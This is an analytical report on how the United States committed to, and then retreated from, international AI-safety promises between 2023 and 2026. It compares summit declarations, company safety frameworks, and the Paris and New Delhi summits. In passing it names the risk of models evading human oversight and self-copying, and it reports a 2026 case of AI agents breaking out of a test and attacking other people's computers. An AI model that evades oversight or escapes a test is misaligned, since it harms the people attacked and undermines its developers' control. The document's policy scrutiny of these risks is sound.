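The table applies the same criteria to each text. A catastrophic harm counts if governments named something that could kill people on a very large scale, even if they avoided the word "catastrophic". Loss of control counts if they described an AI system that acts against human intent or evades oversight, so a general call for "human oversight" isn't enough. A threshold is a level of danger at which somebody has to act, and a test is a way of finding out whether a system has reached it. A duty is a specific action that the United States promised to take. A check is a requirement that somebody confirm whether governments kept their promises.

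| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Threshold or test | Duty on the US government | Deadline or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Yes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Partly: self-copying models | Companies should test; no pass mark | Help propose ways to monitor companies | No deadline; voluntary company reports since 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Partly: "issues of control" | Says developers should test; no threshold | Nothing specific | Another meeting in 2024; no check |
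| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | No | No | Encourages testing before release; no threshold | Nothing specific | None |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | No | No | Possible joint tests; no threshold | Nothing specific | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes: chemical and biological weapons | Yes: evading human oversight | Governments plan to identify thresholds | Help develop proposals | Before the French summit; no check |
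| Safety institutes' mission statement, November 2024 | No | No | Shared testing practices; no threshold | Nothing specific | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Yes: nuclear weapons | Partly: human control of one decision | No | A political promise on that decision | None |
| Council of Europe convention, signed September 2024 | No | No | Testing before first use "where appropriate" | Yes, if the United States ratifies | Regular reports and national oversight bodies, once in force |

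Some of these judgements are debatable. The Lima sentence concerns people handing a decision to a machine, which is closer to passive loss of control than to a system that resists its operators. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) mentions "potential global risks", which could include catastrophes. But the phrase could equally mean fraud and fake images, which most of the funding announced by members was meant to address. The statement also comes from technical agencies acting "in line with our mandates", so it is weaker evidence of what the governments thought.

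### The Seoul promise on thresholds

Near the end of the Ministerial Statement, as published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the ministers said they planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations" and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks.

The statement passes the test for harm because the ministers named biological weapons, and an attack with a contagious pathogen could kill a great many people. It also passes the test for loss of control because they described several ways a model could evade oversight.

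The ministers did not set a usable threshold, which needs a capability, a way of measuring it and a level that counts as too much. They named a capability but gave no measurement or level, only the phrase "meaningfully assist." For example, testers could ask two groups of novices to plan the same laboratory procedure, one with an AI model and one with only the internet. Governments could then agree that a model crosses the threshold if twice as many novices succeed with its help.

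The statement required very little of the United States. American officials could have fulfilled it by joining a few discussions, and no government would have had to accept any proposal that resulted.

The promise had a deadline, the French summit that opened on 10 February 2025, but the ministers did not ask anyone to report on progress. When the date passed without a joint proposal, no government had to explain why, and the Americans could easily have blamed the change of administration in Washington. The Council of Europe's convention handles this better by requiring each party to report on what it has done to apply the treaty within two years of joining, and periodically after that. With a similar clause, the Seoul ministers might still have missed their deadline, but they would have had to acknowledge it publicly.

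### The case that these were words without force

Critics of the commitments can point out that seven of the eight texts are non-binding, and that a government could ignore most of them without anyone being able to prove a breach (last two columns of the table).

The Council of Europe's convention is unusual in being a binding treaty, but it is poorly suited to preventing catastrophe. Commentators in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* complained of loopholes and missing enforcement mechanisms. The treaty has an exemption for national security and gives each party leeway over how to address risks from private companies. It also excludes national defence entirely, along with research on AI systems not yet available for use, unless developers test them in ways that could interfere with human rights. A developer could therefore train a dangerous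 model and keep it in the laboratory without the treaty applying. The exception for testing might cover an experiment in which AI agents break out and attack other people's computers, as happened in 2026, but only after the developer had already set up the test badly.

Another complaint is that governments said least about catastrophic risk where the most countries took part. All 193 UN members accepted resolution 78/265, which mentions no catastrophic harm. The Seoul ministers named two of the gravest dangers, but they represented only 27 countries and the EU.

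Texts agreed by more countries tended to be vaguer about catastrophic risk, but there were exceptions. The Seoul Declaration came from only ten countries and the EU, all friendly to Washington, yet it does not mention weapons or loss of control. China accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. The need for many countries to agree therefore does not by itself explain why a text is vague. Who chose the subject matters at least as much, and in the General Assembly the United States chose development.

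The most serious complaint is that governments left companies to set the real limits. The law firm Freshfields noted that under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company decides which risks are "intolerable". According to Tech Monitor, Bengio welcomed the companies' promises but said in the same statement that they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them. Congress has not passed such regulation.

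### Did the shared language last?

One defense of the commitments is that governments have to agree on what the danger is before they can agree on what to do about it. Biden's officials persuaded dozens of countries to name the same few dangers in writing, in terms that a later administration or another country could reuse.

There is decent evidence that Biden-era concerns about weapons carried over to the Trump administration. Lutnick gave biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples when he set CAISI's priorities in June 2025, and the G7 ministers warned of chemical and biological misuse in May 2026. Trump's diplomats also restated the promise on human control of nuclear weapons. Concern about losing control of an AI system carried over much less. The American delegation in Seoul accepted a detailed description of models that evade oversight, but the Trump administration has not repeated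 it in the G7 texts it has joined.

It is harder to show that the summits deserve the credit. Biden's executive order listed most of these dangers before the Bletchley summit opened, and companies had promised to test for some of them three months earlier. Lutnick's officials could have learned the same terms from the order, the companies' promises, or the developers they met in Washington.

The executive order also complicates the critics' argument about force. It was the only American measure of the period that put legal duties on developers of frontier AI, and Trump cancelled it after less than fifteen months. The non-binding Hiroshima Code outlived it, and Trump's officials have since endorsed the reporting system based on the Code. The Code probably survived because it did not constrain anyone. Still, a binding American rule that depends on one president's signature is not much more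 secure than a voluntary text backed by several governments.

### Did governments do what they promised?

Researchers have written more scorecards for companies than for governments. But several of the governments' promises were specific enough to compare with later events.

| Promise | Text | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes, in Seoul |
| Propose ways to monitor companies | Hiroshima Code | Yes, through the OECD's reporting framework |
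| Develop a network of safety institutes | Seoul Statement of Intent | Yes, and the United States is still a member |
| Work together on testing guidelines | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes, in July 2026, drawing on American guidance |
| Work together on further reports on AI risk | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes, but without an American nominee in 2026 |
| Develop proposals on thresholds | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Apparently not by the deadline |

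This record is better than the phrase "words without force" suggests. The governments built most of what they promised, so the second reply, that the summits left institutions in place, is largely correct. But the promises they kept involved meeting, reporting or comparing methods, and none restricted what an American company could develop. The threshold promise was the only one that might have led to a restriction.

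At the Seoul summit, the leaders, including Harris, affirmed their intention to promote shared scientific assessments such as the International AI Safety Report and to use them to guide national policies "where appropriate". The next day, the ministers resolved to work together on future reports. When the United States declined to endorse the 2026 edition, it stepped back from something it had agreed to less than two years earlier. Few critics seem to have pointed this out, perhaps because it is hard to hold a government to an "intention".

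Institutions also depend on the governments that fund them. CAISI still tests models, but it has a small budget, has changed leadership several times and publishes fewer results, so it can do less than Raimondo seems to have intended.

### Did the companies keep their side?

The third reply is that the Seoul commitments changed what developers do. Several groups have checked this and reached different answers, partly because they asked different questions.

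METR checked whether companies had published a safety framework at all, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had. Seven of the nine American firms that signed in Seoul appear on the December 2025 list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Inflection AI do not, although METR had earlier credited IBM with a similar document.

Some companies were publishing frameworks as early as September 2023, so the idea did not come from the Seoul summit. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived, which suggests that the Seoul commitments at least sped them up. The governments missed the same deadline for their threshold proposals. A company that missed it would be named individually, whereas 27 countries shared responsibility for the proposals, so no single government was clearly at fault.

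The Midas Project (2025), an advocacy group that tracks AI companies, used a tougher standard. Days after the deadline, it reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every component of their commitments. A company can publish a framework that omits a promised component, which is how Meta can be on METR's list and still fail the Midas Project's test. Mistral was still missing from METR's list ten months later.

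Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them, and compared the results with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Their more serious finding is that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word.

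The central promise in Seoul was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep within its limits. Because companies set those limits themselves, the promise is almost impossible to check. A company that has never stopped a project may have found every model safe enough, or it may have interpreted its own threshold generously. Four of the companies on METR's list, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had updated their frameworks by December 2025. Revising a framework may be sensible, but it also lets a company change a threshold before a model reaches it.

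Outside reviewers could help. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares three ways for them to work:

- A reviewer could grade each commitment as written. This is simple, but with a promise as loose as "adequate safeguards", two reviewers could easily disagree.
- The company could turn its commitments into controls, meaning specific steps that leave evidence. For example, a reviewer could look for a signed record that the biological tests finished before a model's release. Auditors already do this for company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law from 2002.
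- A reviewer could judge how well developed the company's processes are, instead of ticking off individual steps.

Reviewing companies' controls seems the most promising way to check whether they keep their Seoul commitments because it leaves less to opinion, although a company could follow every procedure and still misjudge the danger. The commitments do not require such reviews.

The voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House from July 2023 onward are better studied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on them. This group differs from the 16 that signed in Seoul and includes firms such as Adobe, Palantir and Apple. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7% and none scored above 60%.

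The gap could mean that membership helps, since the Forum publishes guidance partly meant to help companies comply, or that the companies that join are those already willing and able to spend money on safety. Either way, Biden's officials got much better results from the leading developers than from the rest. This is somewhat reassuring about catastrophic risk, because the most capable models mostly come from the leaders, but commitments that work mainly for firms with safety staff offer little protection against less careful competitors.

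### From company promises to state law

Another argument for the voluntary commitments is that they helped lead to legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and those that do not can be fined. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

California's legislators also set a numerical threshold, which the Seoul ministers had not done. They defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such an incident might involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, or evading its developer's control, the same two dangers the ministers had called severe. Because the threshold is an amount of harm,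 testers cannot tell from it how capable a model must be before the risk is real.

Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds company frameworks into reporting requirements. A legislature can more easily require a document that most leading firms already publish. But California legislators introduced a bill requiring safety plans from developers in February 2024, before the Seoul summit, and Newsom vetoed it that September. The commitments probably made California's later law easier to pass but did not prompt it.

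State laws do not commit the United States abroad, and they have the same weakness that SaferAI found. If a company's framework promises only to "consider" delaying a dangerous model, a prosecutor can enforce that promise, but the company may still release the model on schedule.

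## Why did the United States refuse to sign the Paris declaration in 2025?

The Trump administration gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. Reporters and foreign officials attributed the refusal to the passages on inclusion, sustainability and international governance, which is plausible but rests mostly on unnamed sources. The refusal is weak evidence of the administration's view of catastrophic risk, because the declaration hardly covers the subject and some of the people most worried about that risk also disliked the text. Vance's speech at the summit is better evidence. He ranked the dangers of AI far below its economic promise but did not deny them.

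### Before the summit

Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, in a document that also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders and gave no reason specific to AI. The Republican Party had promised to cancel it in its 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The cancellation also ended Biden's requirement that developers report on weapons and self-copying models, though neither objection was about those reports. Three days later Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan, and they were still working on it when Vance went to Paris.

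Vance led the delegation, with Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The administration had scrapped plans to send officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security Departments, including staff of the US AI Safety Institute, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). The United States therefore came without its own model testers, although their institute chaired the international network of such institutes. The administration was three weeks old and may simply not have wanted its predecessor's appointees to speak for it. Whatever the reason, the delegation could do little technical work on dangerous capabilities.

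France had also changed the summit's focus. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen at least the name months before Trump's election. It invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people, and Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

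Safety was one of the summit's five official tracks. But according to DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), the organisers removed the safety panels from the main programme at the last minute and moved a discussion of Bengio's report to a side event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, recalled in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, that participants hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer's *Leaked*.

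### What the declaration covers

The declaration's full title is *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy that Canada's prime minister published lists six priorities: wider access to AI; systems that are "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and better coordination of international governance.

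They attached a few practical projects to these aims:

- a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", meant to support digital public goods and help countries that lack data, computing power or skills
- an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency
- a network of observatories on AI and the job market

The signatories also recommitted to starting the two UN bodies on AI promised in the Global Digital Compact, which the United States had accepted under Biden. By signing in Paris, the Trump administration would itself have endorsed those bodies.

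In the declaration's one short paragraph on safety, the governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the text, while "sustainable" appears six times in the body. The governments did not mention weapons, cyberattacks, frontier models, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then. A footnote in the Council of the European Union's version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses, which also excludes AI in nuclear command.

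Signing the declaration would not have created any legal duty for the United States, including a duty to fund or regulate anything. EU members approved the text as a non-binding instrument.

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. News reports gave a total of 61, perhaps because of a late signature. China, India and every G7 member except Britain and the United States signed. Six of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the list: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The absence of the other four attracted much less attention than that of Britain and the United States.

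### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the morning of 11 February, in what CSIS calls his first foreign address as vice president. In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he says near the start that he has not come to talk about "AI safety", the title of the conference "a couple of years ago", but about "AI opportunity". He then sets out four priorities:

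1. American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States should be the partner of choice for other countries.
2. Governments should avoid excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI should be free from ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of censorship.
4. AI should create jobs and raise the productivity of American workers.

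The second and third match the Republican complaints about Biden's order. None of the four is about preventing large-scale harm, and in the best-known line of the speech Vance was dismissive, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He wanted governments to concentrate on power plants and chip factories.

He also argued against safety rules by saying that companies that already dominate a market are often the ones asking for regulation, so politicians should ask whether a proposed rule would help the public or the company. He gave no example of such a company. Earlier in the speech, he had separately complained that European privacy law burdens smaller firms with endless legal costs and leads some firms to block European users.

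A company can have a selfish reason to want a rule and still be right that its model could help someone make a pathogen, so asking who benefits is sensible but does not settle whether the danger is real. Legislators can also write rules that spare small firms. Biden's reporting requirement had applied mainly to models trained with far more computing than the start-ups and graduate students whom Vance wanted to protect were likely to use. The leading companies also disagreed with one another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fox News that Vance had said "a lot of things that I really liked", whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because leaders had not done enough to prepare for safety threats.

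Vance criticised two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers data protection. Neither is about catastrophic risk. He did not name the EU's AI Act, which puts safety duties on developers of the most capable models. He also warned more broadly that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

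Yet Vance said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI and do not strangle it, and he invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them. Harris had similarly hoped in 2023 that American policy would become a model for the world, although that policy had since changed from testing and reporting to light regulation.

### What he said about security

Vance did discuss danger, but mainly from authoritarian governments. He said some of them had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, spy on people and spread propaganda, and he promised to block such efforts. He said the United States would protect its AI and chips "from theft and misuse", work with allies to extend those protections, and keep adversaries from attaining "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He also warned countries against buying cheap, subsidised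 technology from authoritarian regimes, which he said would try to infiltrate their information infrastructure. He did not name China, but listeners almost certainly understood that he meant it, especially since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong free model the month before.

Vance accepted that advanced AI could threaten a whole population if the wrong government had it. He proposed working with allies to deny adversaries the technology, and leaving American developers alone. He did not mention terrorists using a commercial model to make a biological weapon, or a system evading its developers, although American officials in Seoul had accepted both dangers as potentially severe nine months earlier.

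Vance closed his speech with a story about seeing a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands", and compared them to AI, which people could also regard as dangerous. He added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". This remark suggests he did not think the dangers were imaginary. It was the closest he came to stating a safety policy, but it did not commit the government to any action.

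Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in *reflections on VP Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit* that several of the speech's main themes, including the warnings about overregulation, were roughly as expected. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, praised the speech as a rejection of "risk-averse" European regulation.

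### The missing American explanation

Vance never mentioned the declaration. On the same day, the United States "did not immediately explain its reason" for not signing, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. Journalists and analysts had to infer the reason from other sources, and their explanations vary in quality.

The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that Washington opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed to remove such language, along with a reference to "international frameworks". The newspaper named no source for this, but it fits the administration's other decisions. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and a withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Three weeks later, France asked him to endorse a text with "inclusive"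 and "sustainable" in its title. Before the summit, Transformer published a draft of the declaration and predicted from this wording that the administration might not sign.

*US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* cites an official from a signatory country who was at the negotiations and said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. This is the closest thing to first-hand testimony, but the official is unnamed and not American. The explanation also fits the declaration, in which governments listed coordination in international governance among their priorities and backed two new UN bodies.

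Other accounts attribute the refusal to American opposition to regulation. PYMNTS reported that, according to a source close to the organisers, people had expected it because Washington resists strict rules. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, explained the refusal by quoting Vance's speech, assuming that he was giving the reasons for it. Vance may have been doing so indirectly. But the declaration requires no regulation, so a dislike of European law is a weak reason to refuse it unless American officials feared that the cooperation would lead to regulation.

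Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled another Times report that the United States had ruled out any reference to existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. If this is right, it would be the best evidence that Washington objected to warnings about catastrophe. But this account is second-hand, and The Times' article on the refusal does not list existential risk or the United Nations among the American objections.

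American negotiators may have had little influence on the declaration. A draft dated 30 January, published by Transformer, is almost identical to the final text. It contained no warning about catastrophe and already had the references to the environment and the UN, which France kept. So if the Americans demanded changes after that date, they got almost none of them. They may have influenced earlier drafts, but the administration was only ten days old on 30 January and the organisers had their own reasons for playing down extreme risks.

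The administration probably refused to sign because it disliked both the declaration's social and environmental language and its endorsement of international governance. The evidence does not show which mattered more.

### Why Britain did not sign

The British government did explain its refusal to sign. The prime minister's spokesman said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". He added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

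Britain's position seems nearly the opposite of the reported American one. Britain wanted more on security and greater clarity about governance, while the United States reportedly wanted less on governance and nothing on sustainability. CSIS concludes that the two governments refused to sign "for very different reasons".

Some observers doubted the British account. A person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it was too vague. The Times thought Downing Street had sided with Washington, and the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* attributes the refusal partly to "strategic alignment with the US". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Both motives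 could have been at work, since a British government that found the text weak on security would have had little reason to defend it against its most important ally.

### Did the refusal reject AI safety?

Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) and Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* both called the Paris declaration a safety declaration. That label fits the Bletchley Declaration, but the Paris text is mostly about access, jobs and energy.

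Campaigners for AI safety were among the declaration's harshest critics. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign it, according to CSIS. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, said it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He thought signing would not serve the new American administration's interests and that Britain should also consider refusing. A government could therefore have refused out of concern about catastrophic risk, and the British spokesman's complaint about national security was a mild version of that position.

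Britain also refused to sign the declaration, although its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who represented the country in Paris, has said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The Times reported that he still planned mandatory tests that would involve American companies. France signed after its organisers had made safety a minor part of the summit, so whether a government signed was a poor guide to its concern about safety.

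The cancelled reporting requirement, the absence of the safety institute's staff and Vance's remark about hand-wringing still make a good case that the administration had downgraded AI safety by February 2025, but that case would be just as strong if he had signed the declaration. Refusing to endorse a stronger text, with the Seoul ministers' paragraphs on weapons and evasion of oversight, would have been much more informative, but France did not offer one.

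The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li welcomed the speech as the most forceful she had heard from a national leader on AI's opportunities. Macron and the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, both promised to cut red tape, though Macron insisted that people would reject AI they could not trust. Bengio warned that leaders needed to take the major risks "much more seriously". Some European officials were so discouraged that they told CSIS they might stop asking for summits and rely instead on UN bodies and other existing forums.

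Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, thought it would be a mistake to try to cover extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth at the next summit, in India. He thought security needed a separate channel limited to the most advanced models, which would threaten Vance's agenda less because it would not require broad regulation. He suggested that the United States, China and Britain could begin with the threat of criminals and terrorists using AI to attack critical infrastructure, since all three countries had more to lose from such attacks than the attackers did.

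## What did the United States do at the New Delhi summit in 2026?

The United States endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. The day before the declaration came out, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The endorsement is compatible with that position because the declaration creates no new body and all its initiatives are voluntary. The declaration also contains nothing on catastrophic risk, so the endorsement, like the Paris refusal, is weak evidence of how Washington views that risk.

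### The delegation and its offers

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in the third week of February 2026. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), it was the first summit in the series held in a developing country, and India opened it to 300,000 people. The Brookings analysts, who attended, thought it was more a trade show than a policy conference.

The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) names Kratsios as leader of the U.S. delegation, which included Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt and the ambassador to India, Sergio Gor. Vice presidents had led the delegations to Bletchley Park and Paris, so this one was less senior. The White House named nobody from CAISI, but it listed only the most senior members.

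They had come mainly to promote the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. It aims to sell other countries the "American AI stack", meaning everything from chips and servers to models, cybersecurity and applications, as ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, explains. In New Delhi Kratsios announced several additions:

- The Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages.
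- A new branch of the Peace Corps, the Tech Prosperity Corps, will send volunteers to help public services use the technology.
- The Treasury will start a fund at the World Bank, and the Export-Import Bank and other agencies will offer their own financing.
- NIST, through CAISI, will help industry develop standards for AI agents.

Only the last of these, the project on standards for AI agents, has much to do with danger. A secure standard might make it harder for criminals to hijack an agent, but American officials presented the project as a way to win public confidence and did not mention loss of control.

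On 20 February India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative. Bloomberg Law's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) called this a sign that the two countries were resetting ties after a turbulent year. The same day they issued a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". In the text Kerala Kaumudi published, they say they want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear" and believe that a significant risk to the free world is "not the advancement of AI, but the failure to lead it". NDTV reported this as the "greatest" risk, which is stronger than that text. Even so, it is the clearest American statement from New Delhi on how to rank the dangers, and it ranks failing to lead in AI above the dangers of the technology itself.

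Other countries later accepted a milder version. At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 nations signed a statement with the same title, according to South Asian Herald (2026). The section on opportunity in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* opens with a wish for an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation", whereas the Indian and American governments had opened theirs with the subject of fear.

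### Kratsios on governance and risk

Kratsios repeated the administration's rejection of global governance, introducing it as something the administration had "now said many times". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that people will not benefit from AI if bureaucracies and "centralized control" slow its adoption. He also argued that governance must be local because it must serve "particular people". The case for local governance is reasonable for AI in schools or hospitals, but it works badly for a pathogen that someone designs with a model in one country and releases in another. The United States had accepted at Bletchley that many AI risks are best addressed through international cooperation.

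He also welcomed the summits' change of name from "safety" to "action" to "impact". He called it "clearly a positive development" but suspected the change was mostly cosmetic, since forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance still had "a general atmosphere of fear". The hosts had already dropped "safety" from the name by the Seoul summit of 2024, when Biden was president.

Kratsios's main objection to a focus on risk was economic. He said that building AI policy around "safety and speculative risks" inhibits competition, "entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries. In Paris, Vance had made the same point about incumbents. Kratsios did not explain how such policy isolates developing countries, but he presumably meant that they have few giant companies of their own to absorb the cost of rules, and that they get the technology late or not at all if rules also slow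 its spread.

This argument is weak against rules limited to frontier models, because hardly any company in a developing country trains such models, and checking one for knowledge of pathogens would cost a clinic in Kenya nothing. Spending also protects the incumbents better than regulation does. Kratsios boasted that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, which no newcomer could match even without safety rules. But his audience did have the worry he was addressing, as Brookings found that much of the world fears being shut out of AI by economic and regulatory barriers.

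It is unclear which risks he considered speculative. He gave climate and equity as examples of "risk-focused obsessions" and did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The only large-scale danger he named was "tyrannical control" through AI, which he said such obsessions make more likely when pursued in the name of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI voiced a similar fear at the summit. According to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), he said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and that decentralised development was the way to avoid a global totalitarian regime.

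Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, a "foundation for a future of abundance" that he said had gone unrealized for decades. Raimondo had used the nuclear comparison at Bletchley to make the opposite point, that rival powers can cooperate on a dangerous technology. Public fear of nuclear power grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so Kratsios's comparison can also be read to mean that preventing an early disaster might be the best thing a government could do for AI adoption.

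He supported some regulation. He said that rules protecting the public interest are needed to earn the public's trust, and that the administration wanted Congress to protect children, intellectual property and workers and to prevent censorship. He preferred rules for particular uses and sectors. This approach would probably miss the most serious cases, because a general-purpose model that can help with both medicine and nerve agents does not belong to one sector.

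### What he meant by sovereignty

Many governments came to New Delhi wanting "AI sovereignty", or less dependence on American and Chinese companies. Kratsios adopted the term but defined it in a way that suits American exporters. He said "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology for your own people, and that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American infrastructure. He argued that a government should buy the best components now, keep its data at home and let its own companies develop alongside.

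The Brookings analysts largely agree that most countries cannot build everything themselves, and they took his emphasis on local needs as a good sign. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, was more worried about who controls "the turn-on and turn-off button" (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). A country can own a data centre and still lose access to the model that runs in it. The shutdown of two Anthropic models that June, after an order from Washington, supported his concern.

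### Did the United States endorse the declaration?

The United States endorsed the leaders' statement. Reports of Kratsios's speech on Friday 20 February, such as SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), had given readers good reason to expect another refusal. India then delayed publishing the statement by a day to "maximise" the number of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by US, 79 other countries* (2026) reported that by midday on Saturday, Indian government sources were saying that the United States and Britain had both endorsed it.

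The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists the United States among 89 endorsers of the summit's declaration. Other totals differ because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 endorsers when India released the text and 91 three days later. The endorsers include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

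No American official seems to have explained the decision publicly. The White House's summary of the summit does not mention the declaration, but the summary appears to date from the day before the declaration was published.

### What had changed since Paris

The text had changed much more than the American position.

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International governance | Better coordination is a priority | The word "governance" does not appear; cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
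| UN bodies on AI | Signatories recommit to starting them | Not mentioned |
| Environment | "Sustainable" is in the title | Energy-efficient AI systems |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" is in the title | Affordable access; the word "inclusive" does not appear |
| Safety | One short paragraph, which commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits | One section on "secure and trusted AI", with no mention of earlier summits |
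| Legal force | None | None |

The New Delhi declaration leaves out nearly everything that Washington reportedly disliked in the Paris statement. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, including to describe a charter on access to AI resources and a set of principles on retraining workers, and its signatories mostly just "take note" of these projects.

Brookings suggests that the endorsement might show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That is probably right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, which was also non-binding. The difference is in what governments were volunteering for, which in Paris included the two UN bodies.

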